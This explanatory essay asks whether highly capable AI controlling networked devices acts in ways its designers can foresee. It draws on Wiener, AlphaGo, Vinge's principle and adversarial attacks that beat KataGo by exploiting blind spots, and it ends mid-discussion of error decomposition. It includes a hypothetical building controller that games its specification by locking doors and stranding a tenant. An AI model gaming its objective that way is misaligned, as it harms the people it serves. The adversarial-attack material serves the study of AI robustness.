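# Highly capable machines on the internet of things: can their actions in the physical world be foreseen?

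## The worry, its premises and its terms

The internet of things is the collection of physical objects that carry sensors, processors or actuators and exchange data over a network. It can include thermostats, door locks, cars, electricity meters and factory pumps. Since at least the mid-2010s, writers on technology have worried about what would happen if a very capable artificial intelligence controlled such objects. A program that plays a board game better than its makers will make moves they did not expect, but the worst result is a lost game. Unexpected actions by a program that controls heating systems or vehicles would have physical consequences, some of them irreversible.

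### One controller, many buildings

Suppose a property company owns forty office buildings and blocks of flats, and one computer program runs the heating, door locks, lifts and car chargers in all of them. Every building has sensors, which measure something physical and report the measurement: thermometers, contacts on the doors, scales under the lift floors and meters on the chargers. Every building also has actuators, which turn a signal into a physical effect: the valves that let hot water into the radiators, the bolts in the locks, the lift motors and the relays that start the current to the cars.

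The program sits between the sensor and the actuator. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this arrangement as a control loop in its 2023 guide to securing such equipment. The sensor sends its measurement to the controller, the controller compares it with a target value (the set point) and works out a command, and the actuator carries the command out. If a flat is at 18 degrees and the set point is 21, the valve opens, the room warms, and the next reading leads the controller to close the valve a little. Loops can also nest, with one loop supplying the set point for another, so a single program could govern thousands of radiators without controlling each valve itself. The loops run continuously, in cycles of milliseconds to minutes, and no person could approve each command in the fastest ones. NIST contrasts this with a monitoring system, in which the sensors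 report to a person, who then acts. For example, staff see that a server room is overheating and switch on the spare air conditioning.

NIST uses the term "operational technology" for programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world. The term covers building automation and electronic door access, which the forty buildings have. It also covers industrial control systems, the computers and networks that run facilities such as power stations, waterworks and factories. The loop is the same in a block of flats and a waterworks, though the stakes differ a great deal.

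A piece of this equipment is part of the internet of things because it can connect to a network. NIST's glossary entry *IoT device* requires at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Ethernet. In *IoT Product Cybersecurity Guidelines for the Federal Government*, a NIST draft, Fagan, Megas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that definitions vary, but find general agreement that the technology joins sensors and actuators to data processing and networking. They also point out that a voice-activated printer may need a remote server to process what it hears, so that its owner shares the data, and sometimes the control, with somebody else. In the forty buildings, the program that controls the valve in a flat may run in another company's data centre.

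So far nothing in the case needs artificial intelligence. An ordinary building controller follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as opening the valve when the temperature falls below 21 degrees. Suppose the company replaces the rules with a goal, to keep the tenants comfortable for the lowest possible electricity bill, and leaves the program to work out the steps. The program is now an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal, using tools or devices. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research firm, describes the same change in factories. Instead of telling the system to speed up the conveyor, an operator would ask for more output, and the agent would work out how to produce it. The firm reports that the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi already has agents that monitor and maintain 30,000 industrial assets, but it judges most industrial deployments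 to be at an early stage.

For the purposes of this worry, a system is highly capable in a domain if it chooses actions toward its goal better than its designers could. A program that finds cheaper heating schedules than the company's best engineer is highly capable at heating schedules, even if it does nothing else well. The term does not imply consciousness or ill will.

Governments already treat AI in physical equipment as a hazard. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other American agencies and their counterparts in six other countries. The significant risks it lists include a model of an industrial process that drifts over time and the bypassing of safety processes. A mediocre program could cause either, whereas the worry about surprise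 concerns a program that is very good at its job.

### How many devices there are

Ericsson (2026), the network equipment maker, puts the number of internet-of-things connections at 22.3 billion in 2025 and forecasts 47.1 billion for 2031. IoT Analytics estimates 21.1 billion for the end of 2025, and Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) gives 21 billion. These estimates are close, considering that nobody can count the connections directly. The forecasts deserve more caution. In the World Economic Forum's *What happens when the Internet of Things becomes artificially intelligent?* (February 2015), Stephen Balkam, the head of an online safety charity, cited estimates of 50 billion connected devices by 2020, slightly more than Ericsson now forecasts for 2031.

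These figures are a poor guide to how much a program could do in the physical world. According to Transforma Insights, consumer devices made up almost 60 percent of the total in 2025, and by 2035 the largest groups will include electronic shelf labels, connected televisions and smart speakers. A program that controlled a shelf label could make it show the wrong price. Far fewer devices can move a lift or shut a valve in a pipeline, and they are not counted separately in any of the three totals.

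IoT Analytics estimates that fewer than 1 percent of the devices had dedicated AI hardware in December 2025, and expects the share to rise fast. The low share matters less than it seems to, because the intelligence controlling a device can run elsewhere. The radiator valves in the forty buildings, for example, can be very simple as long as they respond to commands from the network.

### Two essays from early 2016

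The worry has two halves, and two essays that appeared about six weeks apart hold one each.

In February 2016, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* that people were building a robot the size of the world without noticing. He described sensors as the internet's eyes and ears, actuators as its hands and feet, and the computing in between as its brain. An internet that senses, thinks and acts is, by his definition, a robot. He expected it to grow more autonomous, at first in simple ways and later with the help of AI. He also expected it to be always on, and thought people might switch off small pieces but not the whole.

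Schneier called this robot benign by and large, since people build it to serve their interests, and the dangers he listed included familiar human ones, such as totalitarian governments and criminals with new tools. The robot would have no single mind. Corporations and governments would control large parts of it and ordinary people small parts, and its behaviour as a whole would be unpredictable because of "millions of tiny goals and billions of interactions". He compared it to the car. Anyone could have predicted that better engines would make cars faster, but hardly anyone predicted the suburbs. The unpredictability in Schneier's essay is therefore mostly about what happens to society, and it would remain even if none of the components were intelligent.

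The other half came from the board game Go. In March 2016 Google's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and in the second game it played a move so strange that a commentator called it "not a human move". *Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable* (Tapson, 2016), also published in The Conversation, contrasts AlphaGo with older chess programs. Its author, Jonathan Tapson, was then at Western Sydney University. The chess programs followed rules and rough guidelines from human experts and calculated further ahead than people can, with reasonably predictable results. AlphaGo had also learned by reinforcement, playing millions of games against itself and adjusting its strategy according to the outcomes. Such a program explores moves that no human player would consider, and in Tapson's view its makers have no insight into the methods it learns.

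He then turned from the board game to real applications, where he thought the scope for surprise was much wider. He wrote that a share-trading AI would rediscover every known method of raising returns and find several new ones. Many of the known methods are illegal price manipulation, and a firm can hardly forbid a trick that no trader has thought of yet. Tapson concluded that it is farcical to hope to predict or manage the worst behaviour of an AI when we cannot imagine its probable behaviour. He also complained that a machine has no real moral sense to restrain it, and suggested as a rule of thumb that anyone about to hand a process to an AI should ask whether they would hand it to a sociopathic genius.

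Tapson's examples are share trading, the care of an elderly relative and the Predator drone. He warned of disaster in "less obviously dangerous domains" but did not mention the internet of things or devices such as thermostats, locks and lifts. Schneier discussed thermostats but not machines that outperform people. The worry combines the two by supposing that a machine with the surprising genius Tapson described will control the kind of devices Schneier wrote about, which act on the physical world.

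Others had already connected AI with everyday objects, though for different reasons. Balkam's World Economic Forum article asked whether computers that program themselves might send "hostile orders" to the chips in household goods, but looked for the answer in theories of consciousness. The day after Schneier's post, one of his readers came closer to the worry discussed here, with a joke about a game-playing AI that takes over the grocery orders based on feedback from the fridge. The idea that a machine's skill might itself be the danger goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about it.

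### The argument in five premises

Put together and set out in order, the worry runs as follows.

1. A machine that is better than its designers at choosing actions will take actions that they cannot predict.
2. What holds on the board holds in the physical world.
3. Some of the unforeseen actions would be harmful.
4. Networked devices would make the harm large or irreversible.
5. Designers cannot rule this out in advance.

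Therefore, highly capable systems connected to the internet of things are a serious long-term threat.

In the forty buildings, premise 1 means that the engineers cannot write down tonight's commands before the program issues them. If they could, they would not have needed the program. The argument includes premise 2 because the evidence for premise 1 comes largely from games, where the rules are complete and both players see the whole board, while a building has valves that stick and tenants who prop doors open.

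Premise 3 concerns harm. Suppose the program discovers that the entrance halls lose less heat when the doors stay locked for ten minutes at a time on cold mornings. No engineer thought of this method, which lowers the bill but leaves an old man standing in the snow. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a system satisfies its objective as written in a way its authors did not want. Premise 4 concerns scale. A human caretaker with the same idea would lock one door, whereas the program can lock all the entrances of forty buildings within the same second. Premise 5 is that the company could not have ruled all this out beforehand by testing, by inspecting the program or by limiting what the locks can do.

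None of the premises contains a probability. Premise 3 uses the word "some", so it is true if even one harmful action is possible, while "serious" in the conclusion suggests that harm is more than merely possible. "Long-term" implies that most of the systems in question are not yet in place.

There is also a shift in the middle of the argument that is easy to miss, because the word "unpredictable" covers two things. Action unpredictability is the inability to say in advance which action a system will take. Outcome unpredictability is the inability to say what state of the world its actions will bring about. A line of probability shows how they are related. If *a* stands for an action and *s* for the state of the world that follows, then

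P(*s*) = Σ P(*a*) × P(*s* | *a*), summed over all the actions open to the system.

Action unpredictability means that the designers' probabilities P(*a*) are spread over many actions. Outcome unpredictability means that P(*s*) is spread over many states. Either can occur without the other.

If the goal is 21 degrees in every flat by eight in the morning, the engineers may have no idea which of a million valve schedules the program will choose and still be confident of the temperature, because every schedule it is at all likely to choose leads to 21 degrees. If the program instead follows a fixed rule and starts all the car chargers at eleven at night, when electricity becomes cheaper, the engineers know the command to the second. But they don't know whether the local transformer will fail, because that depends on how many cars are plugged in and on what every other building on the street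 does at eleven. The term P(*s* | *a*) represents this uncertainty about the result of a known action. Schneier's unpredictability is largely of this kind, while Tapson's begins with the choice of action.

How well an outcome can be foreseen also depends on which part of it one asks about. The goal specifies only the temperature at eight o'clock. Confidence that the house will reach that temperature doesn't justify confidence that nobody will be locked out in the snow.

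Premise 1 is about actions only, while premises 3 and 4 are about outcomes. Premise 5 could mean that designers cannot list the harmful actions in advance, which follows almost directly from premise 1. It could also mean that they cannot exclude the harmful outcomes, which is a much stronger claim and the one the conclusion needs. Tapson moved from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, when he inferred from our failure to imagine an AI's probable behaviour that we could not manage its worst behaviour. But an engineer who cannot predict what the program will do next may still be able to prevent a harmful outcome, for example by fitting every entrance with a handle that always opens the door by hand.

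## Why a superior player's moves surprise its makers

The first premise predates the internet of things. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, gave a lecture on automatic machines in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version of it the following May. In that paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in, and that machines must therefore always remain under human control.

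### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener's main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces it would win and the freedom of movement it would leave, and makes the move with the highest score. The weights never change, so an opponent soon learns how it plays. A learning machine periodically works out which weights would have best fitted its record of won and lost games, then plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. People who had played against it reported tactics that nobody had foreseen.

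Wiener added that people may in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps not until long after it has finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory runs for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen with a machine that acts faster than its supervisors can respond, even if it isn't clever.

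Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, rejected Wiener's conclusions. His reply appeared in *Science* that September under Wiener's title, with "A Refutation" added. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The machine's apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

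Samuel and Wiener were largely addressing different questions. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener's is about what its makers can know and when. Rules can fully determine a result that nobody yet knows. The rules for calculating the decimal digits of pi fit on a page and determine the ten-billionth digit, but nobody knew that digit until a computer calculated it. So even if Samuel was right that a program only follows rules, that does not mean the author of the rules can foresee what it will do.

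Samuel's own research is the best evidence for this. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter. He could not enter the weights himself because he did not know how much each factor should count, or even whether it should count for or against a move, so the program had to learn them.

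The British statistician Good (1962) recalled a cliché of early computing conferences, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought the cliché was becoming less convincing now that computers played draughts and proved elementary theorems. An essay in the magazine anthology Creative Computing (1977) argued that it is wrong to conclude that a programmer can accurately predict the behaviour of a program that learns, because such a program reacts to its surroundings, diagnoses its failures and changes itself.

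Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. He also shrewdly observed that most people in the early 1950s, including Wiener, had underestimated how hard it would be to connect a computer to the real world, and that this difficulty had held back the automatic factory. The absence of disasters up to 1981 is evidence about harm, but it has no bearing on whether programmers can predict what their programs will do, and on that question Wiener had the stronger argument.

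Part of Samuel's argument still holds. If a machine's aims come from its programmer, the programmer has some reason to expect that its actions, however strange, will serve those aims. Wiener, however, warned that if a machine is too fast to interrupt, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is a far stronger player than Samuel's, and its makers described its workings in detail. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game. A program that examined every possible continuation would face about 250^150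 sequences, a number with about 360 digits. For chess, with about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns, the number has about 124 digits. No computer can go through that many sequences in either game, so a program must consider only a few moves at each turn, stop looking ahead at some point and judge the position it has reached. AlphaGo learned which moves to consider and how to judge positions.

AlphaGo learned using neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The first network, the policy network, takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to guess the human expert's move. On new positions, it guessed correctly 57.0 percent of the time, against 44.4 percent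 for the best earlier system. Good players of any kind are hard to predict, and even this good model of human experts missed their move in more than four positions out of ten.

A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and after each game the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less. The copy no longer learned to imitate people. It learned to win, and it soon beat the original network in more than 80 percent of their games. From this self-play the team also took 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and trained a second network to predict who would go on to win. This value network supplies the judgement that lets the program stop looking ahead. (When the team first trained it on whole games, it memorised the results, because one position in a game differs from the next by a single stone.)

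When its turn came in a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which repeated the following steps many times.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves. At each step it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average value that earlier rounds have found for the move, and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
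2. On reaching a position it has not examined, it evaluates that position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and a fast, crude version of the policy plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results.
3. It carries the result back along the line and updates the averages and counts.
4. When its time is up, it plays the move that the search has tried most often.

For P, the team used the network that imitates people. The self-play copy was the stronger player, but the imitating network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The search therefore starts with moves that people would be likely to play, but it can settle on others. Suppose the usual move in some position has a P of 0.3 and a very odd one has a P of 0.0001. At the start, the usual move's bonus is 3,000 times larger. After the search has tried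 it 2,999 times, its bonus has shrunk to 0.3 / 3,000 = 0.0001, the same as that of the untried odd move. The search can therefore eventually try the odd move. If the results are good, the move's average value rises, the search keeps returning to it, and it may become the move that AlphaGo plays.

A programmer can explain every one of these steps, but none of them specifies a particular move. The team could describe exactly how AlphaGo would decide, but the only practical way to learn its decision was to run it. AlphaGo also predicted its opponent's moves, and its prediction could be better than the move played. In an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, AlphaGo's search predicted one reply and Fan played another. In his commentary afterwards, Fan preferred the predicted move.

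### Move 37

Before its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and had beaten Fan Hui five games to none. But experts had found errors in its games against Fan, and expectations for the match were mixed. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, one specialist compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience and expected Lee Sedol to win, while Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the two sides had equal chances.

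AlphaGo won the first two games. At move 37 of the second, playing black, it left a group of stones in the lower half of the board without support and placed a stone just beneath a lone white one in a different area. Cade Metz wrote in *Wired* that the move might have made sense in another situation but was completely unexpected at that place and time (quoted in Snell, 2016, *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*). According to Google Arts & Culture, a match commentator checked his screens again to see whether there had been a mistake, then said, "I think we're seeing an original move." Fan Hui said it was "not a human move" and went on to call it beautiful, according to *The Move That No Human Would Play* (2016).

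The program's own figures were consistent with the onlookers' reaction. In a statement after the match, reproduced by History of Information, the AlphaGo team put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The number presumably came from the policy network, which estimates what a human would play. Google DeepMind, AlphaGo's maker, later shortened the claim to a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which could be misread as the probability that AlphaGo would choose the move. The move was surprising because AlphaGo was much more likely to play it than a human was. Lee's move 78 in game four, the one game he won, received the same estimate, so people can play such moves too.

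The commentators' reaction also shows that an action can be hard to judge even when it is known, which premise 1 leaves out. They could see the stone on the board but could not tell at first whether the move was brilliant or a blunder. If someone had shown them the move an hour early, they might well have advised against it. Suppose the company with the forty buildings has its program submit every heating schedule for approval before any valve moves. The engineers would no longer need to predict the schedule, but they would still have to judge it, and that may be just as difficult when the schedule is better than any they could have devised.

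### Vinge's Principle

The usual explanation for these surprises is meant to apply beyond board games. It takes its name from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A character cleverer than the author would do things the author cannot think of.

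*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one when a task is too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, you could play as well as it does by making the moves you predicted it would make. You don't play that well, so you cannot predict every one of its moves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has turned the same reasoning into a formal proof.

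The conclusion follows, but it is narrower than premise 1 suggests, because it means only that you will fail to predict some of the moves, perhaps just a few. When Deep Blue has to recapture a piece or lose the game, even a beginner can predict the move. The argument also applies only to skill in choosing, since a spectator can predict where a sprinter will run without being able to keep up.

A superior player cannot surprise people with a better move when they already know the best one. No machine can outplay a careful adult at noughts and crosses, for example. Much of what networked devices do is closer to noughts and crosses than to chess. A single radiator valve with a single set point leaves little room for superior play. Better moves that people don't foresee become possible when one program coordinates thousands of valves using the weather forecast, the price of electricity and the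 tenants' habits.

The principle also applies only to people who predict without the help of a machine. In a comment under Arbital's entry, a reader asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by carrying out its computations with pencil and paper. In principle we could, but Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need over three years to reproduce one second of its search. Wiener made much the same observation in 1960, when he conceded that people would understand the machine sooner or later.

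A more serious reply is that engineers can run a copy of the program on a second computer with the same inputs and see what it does. This works well for a chess position, but a copy of a program that controls a building needs the same sensor readings as the original, and the readings for three o'clock tomorrow morning do not exist yet. Engineers can only run the copy on likely readings. "Cannot predict" in premise 1 therefore means that designers cannot work out the action in their heads, and that they can compute it only as far ahead as they know the sensor readings.

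Arbital concludes that anyone who builds such an agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will sense, what internal states it will pass through or what it will output. The property company is in this position when it switches on its program, because it has approved a way of choosing commands without knowing exactly which commands will follow.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

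Deep Blue's programmers did not know its next move, but they knew that it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the surer they could be that it would win. Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure of a superior agent's next action while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal. In the terms used earlier, action unpredictability rises as the agent becomes more capable, while outcome unpredictability falls, at least for the outcome the agent aims at.

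Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* resolves this apparent paradox with a thought experiment. Imagine that you play chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. You don't need great skill to assign accurate probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves, you can give each one 5 percent, and in the long run moves you rated at 5 percent will be played 5 percent of the time. Now imagine another opponent, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down for Deep Blue. If you gave a knight move 60 percent, RandomBlue plays it with 60 percent probability. Your forecast of the next move is exactly the same for both opponents.

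Yet you expect the games to end quite differently. Suppose each game lasts 40 moves, and at every turn you assign 95 percent probability to a few sensible moves and 5 percent to one that looks like a blunder, such as leaving the queen undefended. If your probabilities are sound, you will see about two apparent blunders per game (40 × 0.05 = 2) from either opponent. Nearly all of RandomBlue's will be real blunders, and it has only about a 13 percent chance (0.95^40) of getting through 40 moves without one, so you should win. When Deep Blue leaves its queen undefended, the move is probably good for a reason you have missed.

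The same reasoning applies to a single move. Suppose you think the odd move has a 5 percent chance of being the best on the board, for reasons you cannot see, and a 95 percent chance of being as bad as it looks. Suppose also, for simplicity, that Deep Blue always plays the best move. You then expect it to play the odd move with 5 percent probability, and if it does, your probability that the move is strong rises from 5 to 100 percent. RandomBlue plays the move 5 percent of the time whether it is good or bad, so seeing RandomBlue play it leaves your probability at 5 percent.

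To turn this into winning chances, suppose you would beat RandomBlue 95 percent of the time after a real blunder and 70 percent after a strong move. When RandomBlue makes the odd move, your chance of winning is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70, or about 94 percent. The other winning chances in the table are also only illustrations.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Your forecast that it will make the odd move | 5% | 5% |
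| Probability that the move is strong, after you see it | 100% | 5% |
| Your chance of winning before the move | 3% | 80% |
| Your chance of winning after the move | 1% | 94% |

An unlikely move by Deep Blue should therefore lower its opponent's expectations of winning, while an unlikely move by RandomBlue should raise them. In the notation used earlier, P(*a*) is the same for both players, but P(*s* | *a*) differs because the observer knows that a very strong player preferred Deep Blue's move to all the others. An observer with unlimited computing power would not need that information, because it could work out the move's value and consequences regardless of who made it.

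The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made this point in October 2008, in two blog posts, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. He wrote that he could not predict Kasparov's moves, but his belief in Kasparov's skill led him to expect a final position in which Kasparov had won. A random number generator is also surprising, but its outputs do not tend toward any particular outcome. A creative surprise is an action that the observer did not think of and that serves the agent's goal better than the actions the observer did think of.

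If the program in the forty buildings is as good as its makers believe, an unexpected valve schedule is a sign that the flats will be warm for less money than anyone had hoped. But a broken program could produce the same schedule, so the engineers need other grounds for believing that the program is skilled.

Such grounds can be weaker than they look in hindsight. The AlphaGo team admitted, in a statement reproduced by History of Information, that winning four games out of five had surprised everyone, including the team. Its members knew the program's goal and had an excellent record of its results, though none against a player as strong as Lee. They did not know its moves or the result beforehand. Vingean uncertainty describes a designer who has good evidence that an agent is superior in the situation at hand, and building a powerful agent does not by itself give the designer that confidence.

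### Whether the surprise wears off

People learn, so a move that surprises them one year may be in textbooks the next. Fan Hui said that his games against AlphaGo had shown him things he had not seen before and made him a better player. According to Wikipedia, which cites *Wired*, his world ranking had risen from 633 to around 300 by March 2016. Google DeepMind notes that players of all levels have studied move 37 since it was played. If experts can learn a machine's ideas, premise 1 may hold only temporarily.

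The most direct test of this comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They compared the network's internal activity along the lines of play the program preferred with its activity along inferior lines, and extracted patterns that separated the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept, roughly a kind of plan.

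The researchers then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. They counted a concept as teachable if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples, and as new if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong humans. In the final experiment, four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first, though by different amounts.

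That is good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman program knows, and it counts against Tapson's view that nobody can have any insight into such a program's methods. But only four grandmasters took part, and some of their gain may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. They also saw only concepts that had already proved teachable, so the result cannot show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn.

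The experiment also doesn't refute the argument behind Vinge's Principle. The grandmasters learned to find moves of a kind that AlphaZero had already found. If they could learn to find all of its moves, they would play as well as AlphaZero, and the premise, which is about a superior player, would no longer apply to it. As long as they play less well, they will miss some of its moves. Teaching can narrow this gap, though training the machine further can widen it again.

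People may also learn from a machine's moves only long after it makes them. AlphaZero's chess became public in December 2017, and the study in PNAS appeared in 2025. In a board game the delay does no harm, since the moves stay on record. The engineers in the forty buildings could likewise learn a good deal from last winter's valve schedules, but by then the valves would have opened and closed thousands of times.

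## Surprise from skill, from error and from interaction

Move 37 was hard to foresee because it was better than the moves people had in mind. Machines also surprise their makers for other reasons. Suppose the heating program shuts every radiator valve in one of the forty buildings at midnight in January. It may have calculated, correctly, that the walls will hold enough heat until morning. That would be a surprise from skill, because the move is better than the engineers expected. Or it may have relied on a broken thermometer that reads 30 degrees. That would be a surprise from error, because the program failed where the engineers had assumed it was competent. Or it may have responded to a very high electricity price, which the power company's pricing program set after a rush of demand from other buildings. That would be a surprise from interaction, because the programs all worked as intended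 but together produced a result that nobody designed.

The engineers might call the event unpredictable in all three cases, but they would have to respond differently to each. If the valves closed through skill, the flats will be warm at eight o'clock, and the engineers should ask what else a cold night might affect, such as the water pipes. If the valves closed through error, the engineers can't rely on the program's goal to predict that the flats will be warm. If the valves closed through interaction, the engineers could examine the heating program for weeks without finding a fault.

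### Move 78

The match that included move 37 also had a famous surprise that came from an error. Lee Sedol had lost the first three games when he played the fourth on 13 March 2016. He took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build influence at the top and in the centre, apparently to force an all-or-nothing fight. By move 76, commentators had begun to think his position was lost. At move 78, he wedged a white stone into the centre. Gu Li, another top professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all.

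AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, although it still estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent. Its estimate fell sharply only at move 87, and it then played a series of very bad moves until move 101. It resigned after move 180, as its developers had programmed it to do when its estimate fell below 20 percent.

David Ormerod, who analysed the game for the website Go Game Guru, suspected a known weakness of this kind of tree search, though nobody had yet published an analysis of the program's calculations. To save time, the search neglects lines of play that look irrelevant, and occasionally one of them decides the game. The formula for the search bonus makes this explanation plausible. Move 78 had the same 1 in 10,000 estimate as move 37, so its bonus would have started tiny, and the search may barely have examined it before time ran out.

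Spectators would have had trouble recognising the bad moves by their oddity alone. In game two, commentators took AlphaGo's move 167 for a blatant mistake, but AlphaGo won. The program maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty points. Its moves can therefore look slack when it is comfortably ahead. After three such games, spectators had good reason to treat an odd move as a strong one, as they would with Deep Blue but not with RandomBlue, although that inference was wrong from move 87 of game four.

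The evidence of AlphaGo's skill was sound, but it came from positions unlike the one after move 78. A heating program that had worked very well for three winters could fail in the same way in the fourth if the weather and the tenants' habits combined in a way its training had not adequately covered.

### A superhuman program that loses to amateurs' prey

Lee found his move under pressure during a single game, while Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for such weaknesses systematically in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could also query a copy of KataGo's network about any position, but it could not see the weights. It started from random play against an early, weak version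 of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as its win rate rose.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It created positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed even though it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9 percent of games, and training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

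The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. The attack also works against KataGo without the repair, as the table shows. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so with more visits KataGo looks further ahead.

| KataGo's search before each move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
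|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo, at 4,096 visits, is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Searching further reduces the weakness but does not remove it.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because KataGo badly misjudges these rings. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate of 70 percent at move 79 was a milder case of the same overconfidence. If the company's engineers relied on the heating program to report when it couldn't handle a situation, they might get no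 warning until the pipes had frozen.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose.

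KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing adversary soon won almost no games. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings. They think that with much more training of this kind, finding the attack might eventually take too much computation.

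*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a test of whether KataGo's type of neural network was to blame. The researchers trained a professional-level Go program that used a different type, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it as well. That leaves the training method as a likely cause. A program that only plays against itself meets opponents with the same blind spot, so it may never lose a game because of it. Human amateurs easily learn to recognise the rings.

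These results concern one game, and Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They also required an opponent that was looking for a weakness. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before them. The conditions a heating program ordinarily meets, such as frost, are not chosen to expose its blind spots, so one could go unnoticed for years. This makes accidents somewhat less worrying, but a saboteur could look for blind spots by practising on a copy of the program.

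### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

KataGo misjudges rings again and again, which is why an opponent can exploit the flaw. Other errors appear in one run of a program and are gone in the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error of several AI models was of each sort. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

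Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1.

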